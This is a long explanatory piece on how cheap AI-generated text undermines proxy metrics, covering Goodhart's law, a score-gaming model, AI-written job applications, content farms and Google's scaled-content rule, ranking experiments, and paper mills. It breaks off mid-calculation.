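# Cheap AI-generated content and the gaming of human-designed metrics

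## How metrics fail when faking them gets cheaper

Search engines, universities, online shops and research funders have to judge far more things than they can examine closely, so they mostly rely on numbers. Search engines count links and matching words, universities count papers and citations, and shops average star ratings. Each number is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands for something harder to measure. Citations stand for scientific value, and star ratings stand for how well a product works. Gaming a proxy means raising it without raising the thing it stands for. People gamed proxies long before computers, but it usually took labour because somebody had to write the fake review or the padded paper. Large language models, AI systems trained on text that write fluent prose or code on request, have removed most of that labour.

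Institutions put up with proxies because they lack anything better. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "regulator" for anyone who steers a system by measuring it. The regulator has a goal but knows too little to act on it directly, and so acts on a metric, for instance by admitting whatever scores above some threshold. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes this problem in hiring. An employer cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, and may not find out for some time after hiring, because the job takes time to learn. The employer has to decide based on what is observable, such as education, previous work and other personal data.

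### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem with proxies comes from British monetary policy. Around 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, was estimating a demand-for-money function, an equation that uses incomes and interest rates to predict how much money people will hold. The relationship looked stable, which suggested that the Bank could manage the money supply through interest rates alone. The Bank took this as one argument for lifting its controls on bank lending, and it published the new policy in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, which included interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the equation predicted. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that the equation had failed within a couple of years.

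Goodhart attributed much of this to the change of rules itself, while critics blamed loose policy. The freed banks competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money again, which increases the measured money supply but does very little else. This could happen without anyone deceiving the Bank. The equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not adopted as its main measure, kept working. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern abroad. Between 1972 and 1974, the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure that the country's central bank had chosen to watch. He drew on this pattern in what he calls a jocular footnote, written for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia, where he wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The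 popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later and looser paraphrase.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate public programmes, stated a parallel law in the same period, and Manheim and Garrabrant think he was arguably first. Campbell's law says that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and adds that the indicator will also do more to distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Both happened in a schooling experiment in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas. The contractors' pay depended on how much their pupils' test scores rose, and they taught the answers to particular questions on the final test. As a result, the scores no longer measured learning, and giving pupils the answers replaced some of the teaching.

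### Four mechanisms

Goodhart's law describes an outcome, and quite different processes can lead to it. Manheim and Garrabrant separate four.

Regressional failure comes from noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, picking the highest score selects for luck as well as merit. An employer who interviews fifty people and hires the one who interviewed best will usually get someone able who was also lucky on the day. If luck and ability vary equally and both follow a bell curve, the winner's ability will on average be only half as far above the mean as their interview score. Every imperfect metric has this fault, but it is usually mild because the top scorer is still the best choice. The exception is when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are far more common than on a bell curve. Very strong selection can then yield none of the intended gain, which theorists call "catastrophic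 Goodhart".

In extremal failure, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. For most of adult life, drivers with more years of experience tend to be safer. But someone who picks a chauffeur from a large enough pool purely by years of experience will end up with a 95-year-old, who is probably a less safe driver than many of the younger candidates.

Causal failure happens when the regulator acts on the proxy, or on some link between the proxy and the goal, and so breaks the connection between them. Suppose a city finds that children with many books at home read better, and sends every family a box of books. The number of books per home will rise, but if the books were only a sign of parents who read aloud, the children will read no better than before.

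Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a pupil who realizes that a teacher gives longer essays higher marks will pad their essays. Often the regulator has created the motive by attaching a reward to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variety the cobra effect, after a possibly legendary episode in colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

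The adversarial type overlaps with the others because an adversary can use any of their routes to do damage, whether by searching for lucky errors, pushing the metric into its unreliable range, or setting the number directly. Generated web pages, bulk-produced papers, traded citations and invented reviews are mostly adversarial cases, in which someone other than the metric's keeper inflates it for money or to advance a career. The harm depends on the "optimisation pressure", meaning how hard people push the metric up and how many of them do it. The cost of doing so is one of the main influences on that pressure.

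### A score that people can game

A small model makes the role of price explicit. Each entrant in some competition has a quality q and can add an amount of gaming g, and the evaluator sees only the sum,

s = q + g.

Every point of score is worth v to the entrant. Gaming costs cg²/(2t), where c is a cost parameter that applies to everyone and t is the entrant's own gaming ability. The square makes each further point dearer than the last. The entrant chooses g to maximise

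vg − cg²/(2t).

Setting the derivative, v − cg/t, to zero gives g = vt/c, so people game more when the reward is larger, when they are better at gaming, and when gaming is cheaper.

The score is therefore q + (v/c)t, a mixture of what the evaluator wants to know and something the evaluator does not care about. If quality and gaming ability are independent of each other, the share of the variation in scores that quality explains is

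Var(q) / (Var(q) + (v/c)²Var(t)).

If both variances and v equal 1, quality explains 99% of the variation in the metric at c = 10, 50% at c = 1, and 1% at c = 0.1. The unwanted variation is inversely proportional to the square of the cost, so making gaming ten times cheaper multiplies it by a hundred. As costs fall, the metric can keep working well for a long time and then lose nearly all its value over a fairly narrow range of costs.

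Stakes and cost matter only through their ratio, v/c, so multiplying the reward by ten does the same damage as dividing the cost by ten. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives the general form of this result. In its model, people differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability. As the stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, observed behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

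All of this depends on how much gaming ability varies between entrants. If everyone games equally well, Var(t) is zero, every score rises by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. The only loss is wasted effort, but that can be large. Each entrant puts v²t/(2c) of effort into gaming, and this rises as gaming gets easier, from 0.05 at c = 10 to 5 at c = 0.1 (with v and t at 1), because entrants do so much more of it.

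Language models help poor writers catch up with good ones, which could help preserve the ranking. But to cancel a tenfold fall in c, the spread of t would also have to shrink tenfold, and t covers willingness to cheat as well as skill. An entrant who refuses to cheat has a t of zero however easy cheating becomes, so easier gaming widens the gap between that entrant and one with no scruples.

It is also a strong assumption that quality and gaming ability are independent. If they correlate at 0.5, the shares become 99%, 75% and 32%, and the share never drops below 25% however easy gaming becomes, because gaming ability is some evidence of quality. If the correlation is −0.5, weaker entrants tend to be better at gaming. Once c falls below 0.5, higher scores then go with lower quality, and an evaluator would do better picking at random than picking from the top of the list.

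### What the evaluator can do about it

So far the evaluator has taken scores at face value. A sensible evaluator would notice the inflation and discount the scores, which would also reduce gaming because each point of score would earn less. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this effect. In the paper, the entrant's behaviour is x = η + mβγ, where η is quality, γ is gaming ability, m is 1/c, and β is the weight that the evaluator puts on the score. This is the score model in different notation, with β as the reward v.

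A naive evaluator sets the weight on the scores at 1. An evaluator who keeps re-estimating from fresh data lowers the weight, then adjusts it up or down as behaviour changes, until it settles at a fixed point where it is exactly what the data justify. Frankel and Kartik prove that the evaluator can do better still by committing to a weight below the fixed point, which means deliberately ignoring some of the information in the scores. A small cut below that point barely harms the evaluator's use of the scores but makes them meaningfully more informative.

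Solving their equations with both variances at 1 and no correlation gives the following shares of score variation that quality explains.

| Cost of gaming (c) | Scores taken at face value | Scores discounted to the fixed point | Evaluator commits to a lower weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 50% | 68% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 20% | 28% |

Discounting scores works much better than taking them at face value, but it does not restore the metric. At c = 0.1 the best weight is about 0.16, so an extra point of score adds only about a sixth of a point to the entrant's reward, and the evaluator treats everyone nearly alike. The evaluator's decisions then have an average squared error of 0.77, compared with 1 if scores were ignored altogether. Stopping at the fixed point gives 0.80, so the extra commitment reduces the error only slightly when gaming is this easy.

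A commitment to respond less to a metric is also hard to sustain when many evaluators compete. A single search engine can decide to respond less to the signals websites give it, but a bank that alone relies less on credit scores gives its rivals an advantage. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about colleges and admissions tests. In such markets, the fixed point is the likely outcome unless a government or an agreement among the evaluators changes it.

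### Costly signals, and what happened to cover letters

Spence's older economic model explains why evaluators can trust some of the things people do to impress them. In the model, a signal separates good applicants from bad only if it costs the good ones less. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Education doesn't change what they are worth, but a quantity y of it costs the weaker workers y and the stronger ones y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The weaker workers won't get that much education if 2 − y* is less than 1, which means y* is above 1. The stronger ones will get the education if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, which means y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly.

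If some technology cuts both costs to a tenth, the same arithmetic puts the bar between 10 and 20, and it sorts applicants as well as before. Lower costs alone therefore don't ruin this kind of signal, provided that the evaluator can raise the bar and the better applicants keep their cost advantage. Both conditions look doubtful for written text. A cover letter can only get so good, so the evaluator soon can't raise the bar any further, and if a language model writes an equally good letter for everybody, the better applicants lose their cost advantage.

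Online hiring gives a fairly direct test. On Freelancer.com, a marketplace for contract work, workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that proposals written for the specific job worked as signals of ability in Spence's sense before generative AI, and that language models disrupted this. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform's release of an AI cover-letter tool to some workers. Access to the tool made letters fit the job posts more closely. After its introduction, the correlation between a well-fitted letter and a callback from the employer fell by 52%. The fall was immediate, and it was larger among experienced employers, who turned to workers' past records instead. The 52% measures how far employers stopped relying on the letters, which is only indirect evidence of how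 much the letters still revealed. Still, the discounting story predicts both this fall and the shift to past records, which take longer to fake.

*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved the cover letters of weaker applicants most. In the score model, this is a negative correlation between quality and gaming ability. The improvements were in standard passages that recruiters give little attention, so interview invitations did not rise. The letters still became less informative overall.

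A metric can also stay informative, or become more so, when people game it. In Cowgill's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, generative AI can either flatten the differences between applicants or reveal skill more clearly, depending on the covariance term. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar Brazilian students who took the same standardised test, some as a low-stakes check on their schools and some as the entrance exam for leading universities. High stakes widened the gap between rich and poor students, which fits with richer families paying for test preparation, but the high-stakes scores were more informative about how students later did in college. Berman and Katona's *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Rankings* shows in theory that, under certain conditions, search rankings can become better when websites put some effort into climbing them without improving their own quality.

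The score model cannot produce results like these because it assumes that s equals q when no one games the score, so gaming can only make the score less accurate. Real scores are noisy to begin with, and if the better entrants also game harder, their gaming can add information about quality. For generated text, the main question is whether the heaviest users are also the people with the most to offer. Preparing for an exam takes months and probably suits able students, while generating a hundred articles demands much less of anyone.

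### More attempts, and the cost of checking them

The score model also assumes a fixed number of entrants, but cheap generation increases that number. If an attempt costs k and brings a reward R when it succeeds, it is worth making when its chance of success exceeds k/R. With a reward of $2,000 and a cost of $1,000, the attempt needs better than a 50% chance. At a cost of $5, the break-even chance is 0.25%, or one success in 400 tries. People then have a reason to attempt fakes that they would previously have skipped because they would almost certainly fail.

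As gaming a metric gets cheaper, detection has to get better. If catching half of all attempts is enough to make gaming unprofitable when each attempt costs $1,000, the metric's keeper has to stop 399 in every 400 when each costs $5. Even a filter that stops 99% of gamed items and wrongly stops only 5% of genuine ones can fall well short. If it screens 10,000 gamed items and 100 genuine ones, it lets through 100 gamed items and 95 genuine ones, so more than half of what the metric counts is fake.

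Penalties can partly offset the lower cost of faking. If a failed attempt costs the person behind it $1,000 through a fine or a ban, the chance of success needed to break even on a $5 attempt goes back up to about 34%. This works only where the metric's keeper can find the person and prove the case, and where the person can't erase their record by opening a new account.

Generation cost is the cost of producing one item that a metric will count. Checking cost is what the metric's keeper spends to tell whether an item is genuine or gamed. Suppose each check takes $50 of somebody's time. If generating an item costs $1,000, someone who spends $2,000 on gaming the metric produces two items, which cost the keeper $100 to check. If the generation cost falls to $5, the same $2,000 produces 400 items, and the keeper's bill rises to $20,000 even though each check still costs $50.

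Language models have made text much easier to produce, but there is no reason to expect checking it to become easier at the same rate. A careful reader of a research paper still has to ask whether the data exist and whether the analysis makes sense, and can no longer rely on clumsy prose as a first warning because machine text is fluent. AI can do some of the checking too, which could narrow the gap, most plausibly where the text can be compared with something outside it, such as by confirming that a cited reference exists. In other settings, the people relying on a metric may have no time to check at all. Employers on Freelancer.com receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, Galdin told Tuck School of Business in *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, and few people with a small job to fill can verify that many applicants.

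## Search rankings and AI-written content farms

A content farm is a site or group of sites that publishes text in bulk to win search traffic and advertising money. Some farms show adverts and earn a little from each visit. Others use affiliate links, which pay the site a commission when a visitor follows one to a shop and buys something. Both kinds depend on Google for most of their visitors, and Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, cite a finding that more than 97% of clicks go to the first page of results. Google also often supplies the tools that sell the farms' advertising space, as Nieman Lab's *Google wants to redirect traffic from AI-generated spam blogs to legit websites* (2024) points out.

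A page's ranking is a proxy for how useful it will be to the searcher. Google considers links, matching words and the reputation of the whole site. Content farms were gaming these signals before language models arrived. *It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen* (Confino, 2024) describes a German study of searches for product reviews, which found that higher-ranked pages tended to have worse text and more affiliate links. Google replied that product reviews are a small part of what people search for. The study also found that Google did better than Bing and DuckDuckGo.

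Language models made articles much cheaper to produce. Suppose that each visit earns a content farm two cents. A $50 freelance article needs 2,500 visits to pay for itself, so the farm will only commission articles on fairly popular subjects. If a model writes the article for one cent, it needs an average of only half a visit. At that price it makes sense to publish a page for almost any phrase someone might search for, even if most of the pages never attract a reader.

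### Google's rule against scaled content

Google introduced its rule against "scaled content abuse" on 5 March 2024. It defined this in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. An older rule had covered "automatically-generated content", which worked when machine text was easy to recognise. By 2024 machine text was often no longer easy to recognise, as Google acknowledged in *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024), so the new rule applies whether people, software or both produced the pages.

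This means Google does not have to prove that a machine wrote something. But the rule now depends on the publisher's purpose and on whether the pages have any value. A search engine cannot observe either directly, so enforcement still has to rely on signals that a farm can try to imitate.

Google expected its March 2024 changes, together with work it had begun in 2022, to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%. In April 2024 it reported a 45% reduction. Both figures come from Google's own evaluations, and the announcement gives no method outsiders could use to check them.

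The definition has hardly changed since. Google's current policy gives examples of the abuse, including using generative AI to make many pages without adding value and spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are. Sites that break the rule may rank lower or disappear from the results if automated systems or human reviewers catch them. The policy now also counts attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in Google Search as spam. Google clarified this in May 2026 without adding new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

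Google does much of its enforcement through "spam updates", which improve detection systems such as SpamBrain, its AI-based spam filter. It had released four of them in 2026 by early October, according to *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026). *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) cites website owners' accounts, which suggest that the August update mainly hit mass-produced AI text. *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (GSQi, 2026) likens these updates to patches for spam that gets past the main ranking system. Their frequency probably reflects both stricter enforcement of Google's rule and more spam getting through.

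In October 2026 Lily Ray, a consultant who helps sites recover from Google penalties, predicted that a large ranking update was close. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google November 2026 Core Update Rolling Out* that Google started a broad update on 10 November but described it as "a regular update".

### How much AI text reaches the top results

The most widely quoted numbers come from Graphite, a firm that sells search engine optimisation (SEO), which helps sites rank higher in search results. Graphite took 65,000 articles published from January 2020 to May 2025 from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It ran them through an AI detector called Surfer and counted an article as AI-generated if Surfer attributed at least half of it to AI. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* reports that AI-generated articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024 and that the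 two have been roughly level since. In a second study, Graphite found that AI had generated only 14% of the articles ranking in Google Search and 18% of those cited by the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity.

These are shares of flagged articles, and the detector makes mistakes. In Graphite's test, it flagged 4.2% of human articles by mistake (false positives) and missed 0.6% of AI articles (false negatives). If p is the true share of AI articles, the share f that the detector flags is

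f = p(1 − 0.006) + (1 − p)(0.042).

Solving for p gives

p = (f − 0.042) / (1 − 0.006 − 0.042).

When the detector flags 14% of ranking articles (f = 0.14), the estimated true AI share is 0.098/0.952, or about 10%. Of every 1,000 ranking articles, the detector flags 140, but people wrote about 38 of those. The correction matters less when AI articles are common, because there are fewer human articles to misjudge. If the detector flags half of new articles, the estimated true share is 48%.

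Graphite measured these error rates only on AI articles it had generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o and on articles from before ChatGPT's launch, which people had almost certainly written. A detector could easily miss a larger share of text that comes from newer models or that an editor has reworked. The last column below shows what the same flags would imply if the detector missed 30% of AI articles.

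| Articles | Flagged as AI | True share at the tested error rates | True share if the detector misses 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly published | about 50% | 48% | 70% |
| Cited by chatbots | 18% | 14% | 21% |
| Ranking in Google | 14% | 10% | 15% |

In both of the corrected columns, AI's share of new articles is 4.7 times its share of ranking articles. The miss rate cancels out of that ratio if it is the same for both groups. It may not be, because the AI articles that rank well are probably the most carefully edited, which would make them the hardest to detect. If the detector missed half of the AI articles among ranking pages, the true share there would be 21%, still far below AI's share of new articles.

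Many of the pages that rank today may predate ChatGPT, which would lower AI's share even if Google treated every new page alike. The gap therefore probably overstates how strongly Google's systems select against AI text. Graphite also has a commercial interest in finding that cheap articles rarely rank, because it sells help with ranking.

### What happens to AI pages after publication

SE Ranking, which sells SEO software, tested the content farm's strategy. Its chief marketing officer, Bogdan Babiak, describes the experiment in Search Engine Land's *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search*. The company bought 20 new domains, each for a different subject, and put 100 unedited AI-written articles on each. Every article targeted a "how-to" search phrase with little competition. After submitting the sites to Google, the researchers left them alone for 16 months.

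The farm did well at first. Within 36 days Google had indexed 71% of the pages (added them to the database it draws results from), and 28% of the ranking pages were in the top 100 for some search. By then the sites had appeared in results 122,000 times and received 244 clicks. After two and a half months, the totals had reached 527,000 appearances and 782 clicks. The rankings then collapsed, and by about the third month only 3% of pages were still in the top 100, although most remained in Google's index. Over the full 16 months the 2,000 articles attracted 1,381 clicks, more than half of them in the first two and a half months.

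That is about 0.7 clicks per article. At two cents a visit, the whole farm would have earned about $28, slightly more than the $20 it would cost to generate the articles at one cent each. But 20 domains at, say, $10 a year would cost $200 for the first year. Under these assumptions, the text is no longer the main expense, and the farmer still needs a site that Google already trusts. Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its domain, so a page on a respected site starts with an advantage. This helps explain why some spammers buy expired domains with a good history or pay to publish on established sites. Google introduced rules against both practices on the same day as its rule on scaled content.

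Babiak blames the collapse on the sites' lack of authority, named experts and original material. The experiment cannot separate these causes from AI authorship, because it had no comparison group of human-written articles on equally new and unconnected sites, which might also have fallen in the rankings. After Google's spam update in August 2025, the share of pages in the top 100 rose back to 20%, perhaps because the update had pushed down some of their competitors. This rise fits badly with the idea that a search engine steadily filters out AI text. Of the ten sites that gained visibility, six soon lost the gain and four kept a small improvement. SE Ranking sells SEO tools, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that AI cannot replace SEO. Semrush, which owns Search Engine Land, also sells SEO tools.

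A larger study suggests a much smaller effect. Ahrefs, another SEO software company, looked at the top ten results for 100,000 searches in June 2026 and scored about 150,000 pages with its own AI detector. Law (2026) reports in *Google Doesn't Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* that pages with at least 80% AI text made up 8.4% of first-place results and 11.7% of tenth-place results. The detector scored 5.3% of pages in the top three as entirely AI-written. In a separate sample of about 100,000 pages, Ahrefs found that Google had indexed 49% of the pages with the least AI text and 40% of those with the most.

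If pages are classed as AI-written at 50% AI text, the threshold Graphite used, they make up about 18% of the top three positions in Ahrefs' results. This is a little above Graphite's 14%, but the two studies differ in their detectors, dates and kinds of page. Law gives no error rates for the Ahrefs detector. If it wrongly scored even one human-written page in 25 as entirely AI-generated, those errors would account for most of the 5.3% scored that way.

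Law also found no sudden fall in how often heavily AI-written pages appeared in results. This seems to contradict SE Ranking, but the two studies followed different kinds of page. Ahrefs used only live pages for which it had traffic data, so it would have missed farms whose owners had given up, and many of its pages were probably on established sites. The heavily AI-written pages did appear only a half to a third as often as the others. Law's explanation is that Google penalises poor content and that AI content is often poor. This is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it because it did not measure quality. Ahrefs sells the detector that produced the scores, and it also sells tools to people who may want to publish AI text.

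### What happens when the ranker sees only the text

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a controlled experiment at NAVER, which runs a search engine. The researchers set the share of AI pages in advance and observed how a ranking system handled them. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and used Google to collect ten web pages for each. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, then wrote 20 more pages per question by combining random selections of the originals. The prompt asked the model to act as an SEO specialist and include distinctive keywords from the original pages.

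Each of the experiment's 20 rounds added one AI-generated page per question, until AI pages made up 67% of the pool. Two systems ranked the pages. One was BM25, a standard formula that scores a page by how often the query's words appear in it, giving more weight to rare words. The other was a language model that read the pages and put them in order. Another language model wrote an answer from the top ten pages, and a stronger one judged whether the answer was correct.

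| AI share of the pool | AI share of top ten (BM25) | AI share of top ten (language model) | Correct answers (BM25) | Correct answers (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69% | 70% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 68% | 70% |

Both rankers favored AI-generated pages, which made up a larger share of the results than of the pool. In the last round, each question had 20 generated pages and 10 originals competing for ten places, and generated pages took about eight. A generated page therefore had about a 40% chance of reaching the top ten, compared with about 20% for an original. Answers stayed as accurate as before, so anyone who monitored only accuracy would have missed the change.

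The rankers were to some extent picking better pages, so it is not obvious that these pages were gaming the ranking. The judge found the correct answer in 67% of the generated pages and 52% of the originals, probably because each generated page combined several sources. Yu and colleagues worry about a loss of diversity, since one model had rewritten most of what the system now relied on. They inferred this loss from the share of AI pages and did not measure how much the pages' contents differed.

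They also tested misleading pages, in which a model had swapped names and figures for plausible wrong ones. When these made up 67% of the pool, they took 19% of the top ten under BM25 and about 0.1% under the language-model ranker. Accuracy under BM25 fell only from 68% to 66%, because the model writing the answers almost never cited the false pages, even when they ranked in the top ten. The language-model ranker could therefore filter out falsehoods, but there is no reason to expect it to filter out competent summaries of other people's work.

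Neither ranker had information about who had published a page, how old the site was or who linked to it. Google does use such information, and SE Ranking's articles fell in its results. This contrast suggests that much of Google's protection comes from evidence outside the text, which a language model does not make easier to acquire. The comparison is only suggestive, because the pages given to the rankers were generated with access to the ten best existing pages on each question, and SE Ranking's articles were not.

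### Writing for AI answer engines

Search engines increasingly answer questions themselves. Google places an "AI Overview", a generated summary with links to its sources, above the ordinary results. In December 2025 Grossman and colleagues submitted 11,500 queries to Google and found that a summary appeared for 51.5% of the queries that best represented real users. On average, 18% of the sources in either the summary or the ordinary results appeared in both. The summaries drew less on popular websites, and less on government and educational ones, than the ordinary results did. If a site's standing helps protect ordinary rankings from manipulation, AI answers may be easier to manipulate.

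An industry now edits web pages so that AI systems will cite them or recommend a product, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Grossman and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how well it works. One popular tactic is for a company to publish a "best of" list with itself in first place. Rijo reports that Ray tested 100 searches for business software and found that when Google's AI answers cited such a list, they left its publisher out of their recommendations 83% of the time.

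Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated what happens when many publishers keep doing this. They took documents from six areas, with 20 queries in each area and between five and ten documents competing for each query. The simulation then repeated a cycle 20 times:

1. A language model ranks the documents for each query. It does this five times with the documents in shuffled order, and the simulation averages the results.
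2. A statistical model compares the top 10% of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as word count, number of paragraphs and similarity to the query. It selects the five features that best separate winners from losers.
3. A second language model rewrites about 29% of the losing documents so that they move toward the winners' average on those five features. Its instructions are to keep the facts and invent nothing.
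4. At the start and after every fifth round, a third model rates each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The rewriting instructions, such as breaking the text into more paragraphs and mentioning more recent years to make the page seem fresh, resemble ordinary SEO advice. In a separate check, a document that an AI answer cited outranked an uncited one about 85% of the time, so a high rank in the simulation is a reasonable stand-in for visibility in AI answers.

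Gao and colleagues then measured how closely each document matched the winners' profile and used Spearman's rank correlation to test whether the closest matches were also the best documents. The correlation is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Area | Correlation at the start | Correlation after 20 rounds | Change | Quality at the start | Quality after 20 rounds |
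|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | −0.047 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | −0.067 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | −0.018 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | −0.107 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | −0.104 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | −0.065 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation fell in all six areas, by an average of 0.068, which is more than half of the starting average of 0.12. About four fifths of the average fall came in the first five rounds. The starting correlation was already weak, so the features that won rankings were a poor guide to quality even before any rewriting.

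Quality held up much better. It rose in retail and barely moved in news and debate. In books and video games it fell at every check, but by less than 0.2 points in total on the five-point scale. For the most part, the rewriting left the documents about as good as before but made the winning features less informative. The score model in the previous section predicts this pattern when gaming gets easier.

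Rewriting a document 20 times might weaken the correlation whatever the aim, so Gao and colleagues ran a control in three of the areas, using the same rewriting process with randomly chosen targets. The correlation changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main experiment. This supports the claim that optimizing for the ranking caused most of the decline, but the evidence is weaker in debate and news. In debate, the control started from a correlation of 0.009, so there was almost no correlation to weaken. In news, the correlation fell about a third as much in the control as in the main experiment.

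The results are also noisy. The correlation in news was higher after 15 rounds than at the start, then dropped sharply by round 20. A variant of the debate simulation, with a slightly different rule for choosing which documents to rewrite, began with a correlation of 0.050, compared with 0.104 in the main simulation, although no document had yet changed. That gap is as large as some of the reported falls. The quality scores come mainly from a language model, whose ratings correlated at 0.58 with those of human readers on a sample of 60 documents.

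The simulation's ranker also never changed in response to publishers, whereas Google revises its systems several times a year. The simulated publishers could see unusually clearly what the ranker rewarded, which would tend to speed up the damage. But they acted independently and did not plan ahead, and real publishers may be more cunning. CHASE shows how a ranking signal can degrade when nobody maintains it, but not how quickly a maintained signal would degrade.

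### Defended rankings or quiet dependence

In the NAVER experiment, AI pages took a larger share of the top results than of the pool. The live data show the opposite pattern, as AI pages seem to make up about half of new articles on the web but only a tenth to a fifth of what ranks. For ordinary Google results, this supports the view that the rankings are defended, at least against farms that put unedited text on unknown sites. Such a defence can work without recognising AI text, by making the text nearly worthless unless it appears on a trusted site.

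A better-resourced publisher with a trusted site can also use a model to summarise what others have written. The rule on scaled content covers this if the pages add no value, but a fluent, accurate summary is hard to tell from a useful page, and many readers do find it useful. Dependence on such pages could grow unnoticed. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Results Still Rank Heavily AI-Flagged Pages* notes that as AI help becomes part of everyday writing tools, a detector score may reveal less about how someone made a page.

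Stable accuracy would not settle the question either, since accuracy was also stable in the NAVER experiment. Summaries depend on people continuing to publish originals. The experiment kept all of its originals in the pool throughout, but on the web, a publisher who loses readers to summaries may stop writing. None of these studies measured whether that is happening.

It is unclear whether AI's share of top results is growing. Ahrefs' 2025 study found almost no correlation (0.011) between AI text and ranking position, while its 2026 study found that pages with more AI text ranked slightly lower. As Search Engine Journal points out, the two studies used different samples and measures, so the difference between them does not establish a trend.

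## Publication counts and papers mass-produced from public health data

Many universities, hospitals and research funders compare researchers by counting their papers. The count is a proxy for what someone has contributed to knowledge, and it can decide who gets a promotion or a higher salary. Sabel, Knaack and colleagues (2025), in *Fake publications in biomedical science*, give the example of Beijing, where the health authorities require physicians to publish a fixed number of first-author papers to qualify for promotion. The papers must appear in journals on a selective list, the Science Citation Index, and the requirement applies even to doctors who spend the whole week treating patients.

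People were pushing up publication counts long before language models could write papers. Fire and Guestrin (2019), in *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics*, analysed more than 120 million papers. Researchers who began publishing around 1950 averaged 1.55 papers in their first ten years, while those who began around 2000 averaged 4.05. Over a similar period, the average paper shrank from 14.4 pages to 8.4. The average number of authors per paper grew from 1.41 in 1900 to 4.51 in 2014. Fire and Guestrin conclude that the number of publications is no longer a good metric. They also cite Fanelli and Larivière's finding that output per scientist has mostly fallen when credit for each paper is divided among its authors. Much of the rise therefore seems to come from putting more names on each paper. Some of those names reflect larger teams, but adding a colleague who did little is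 also one of the easiest ways to raise a publication count.

### How paper mills make and sell papers

Paper mills are businesses that mass-produce low-quality or fabricated research papers and sell authorship to people who can't or won't write their own. Sabel and colleagues found more than a thousand agencies advertising help with academic writing, though some may be honest language editors. The mills charge between $1,000 and $25,000 per paper, depending on the topic, whether the order includes fake experiments, and the target journal's impact factor (roughly, how often other papers cite its recent articles).

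*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes how paper mills produce and sell papers. A mill probably starts with a template of ready-made sentences and changes the specialist terms from one paper to the next. It adds invented data or reused images, and sells authorship to people who may never have worked together. It may then send the manuscript to several journals at once until one accepts it. Some mills also sell citations.

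In 2022 a paper mill in Guangzhou wrote to Sabel, who edits a biomedical journal, and offered to pay him $1,000 multiplied by the journal's impact factor for each article he published. At an impact factor of 2.36, that would be $2,360 per article. In later emails, the mill said it produced more than 100 manuscripts a month with 100 employees and over 300 freelancers. It also offered reviewers who would be "more friendly". The proposed bribe alone exceeds the price of the cheapest papers, so customers are often paying for acceptance as well as text, and a language model makes only the text cheaper.

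Sabel and colleagues also estimated how common fake papers are. Their screening rule adds a point for each of four features, including a private email address and a hospital affiliation, and subtracts points for others, such as an institution with a large research output. It flagged 94% of 400 known fakes, 11.5% of 400 presumably genuine papers, and 16.3% of 1,000 papers from 2023. Correcting for errors in the same way as for the AI detectors in the previous section gives

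(0.163 − 0.115) / (0.94 − 0.115) = 0.058,

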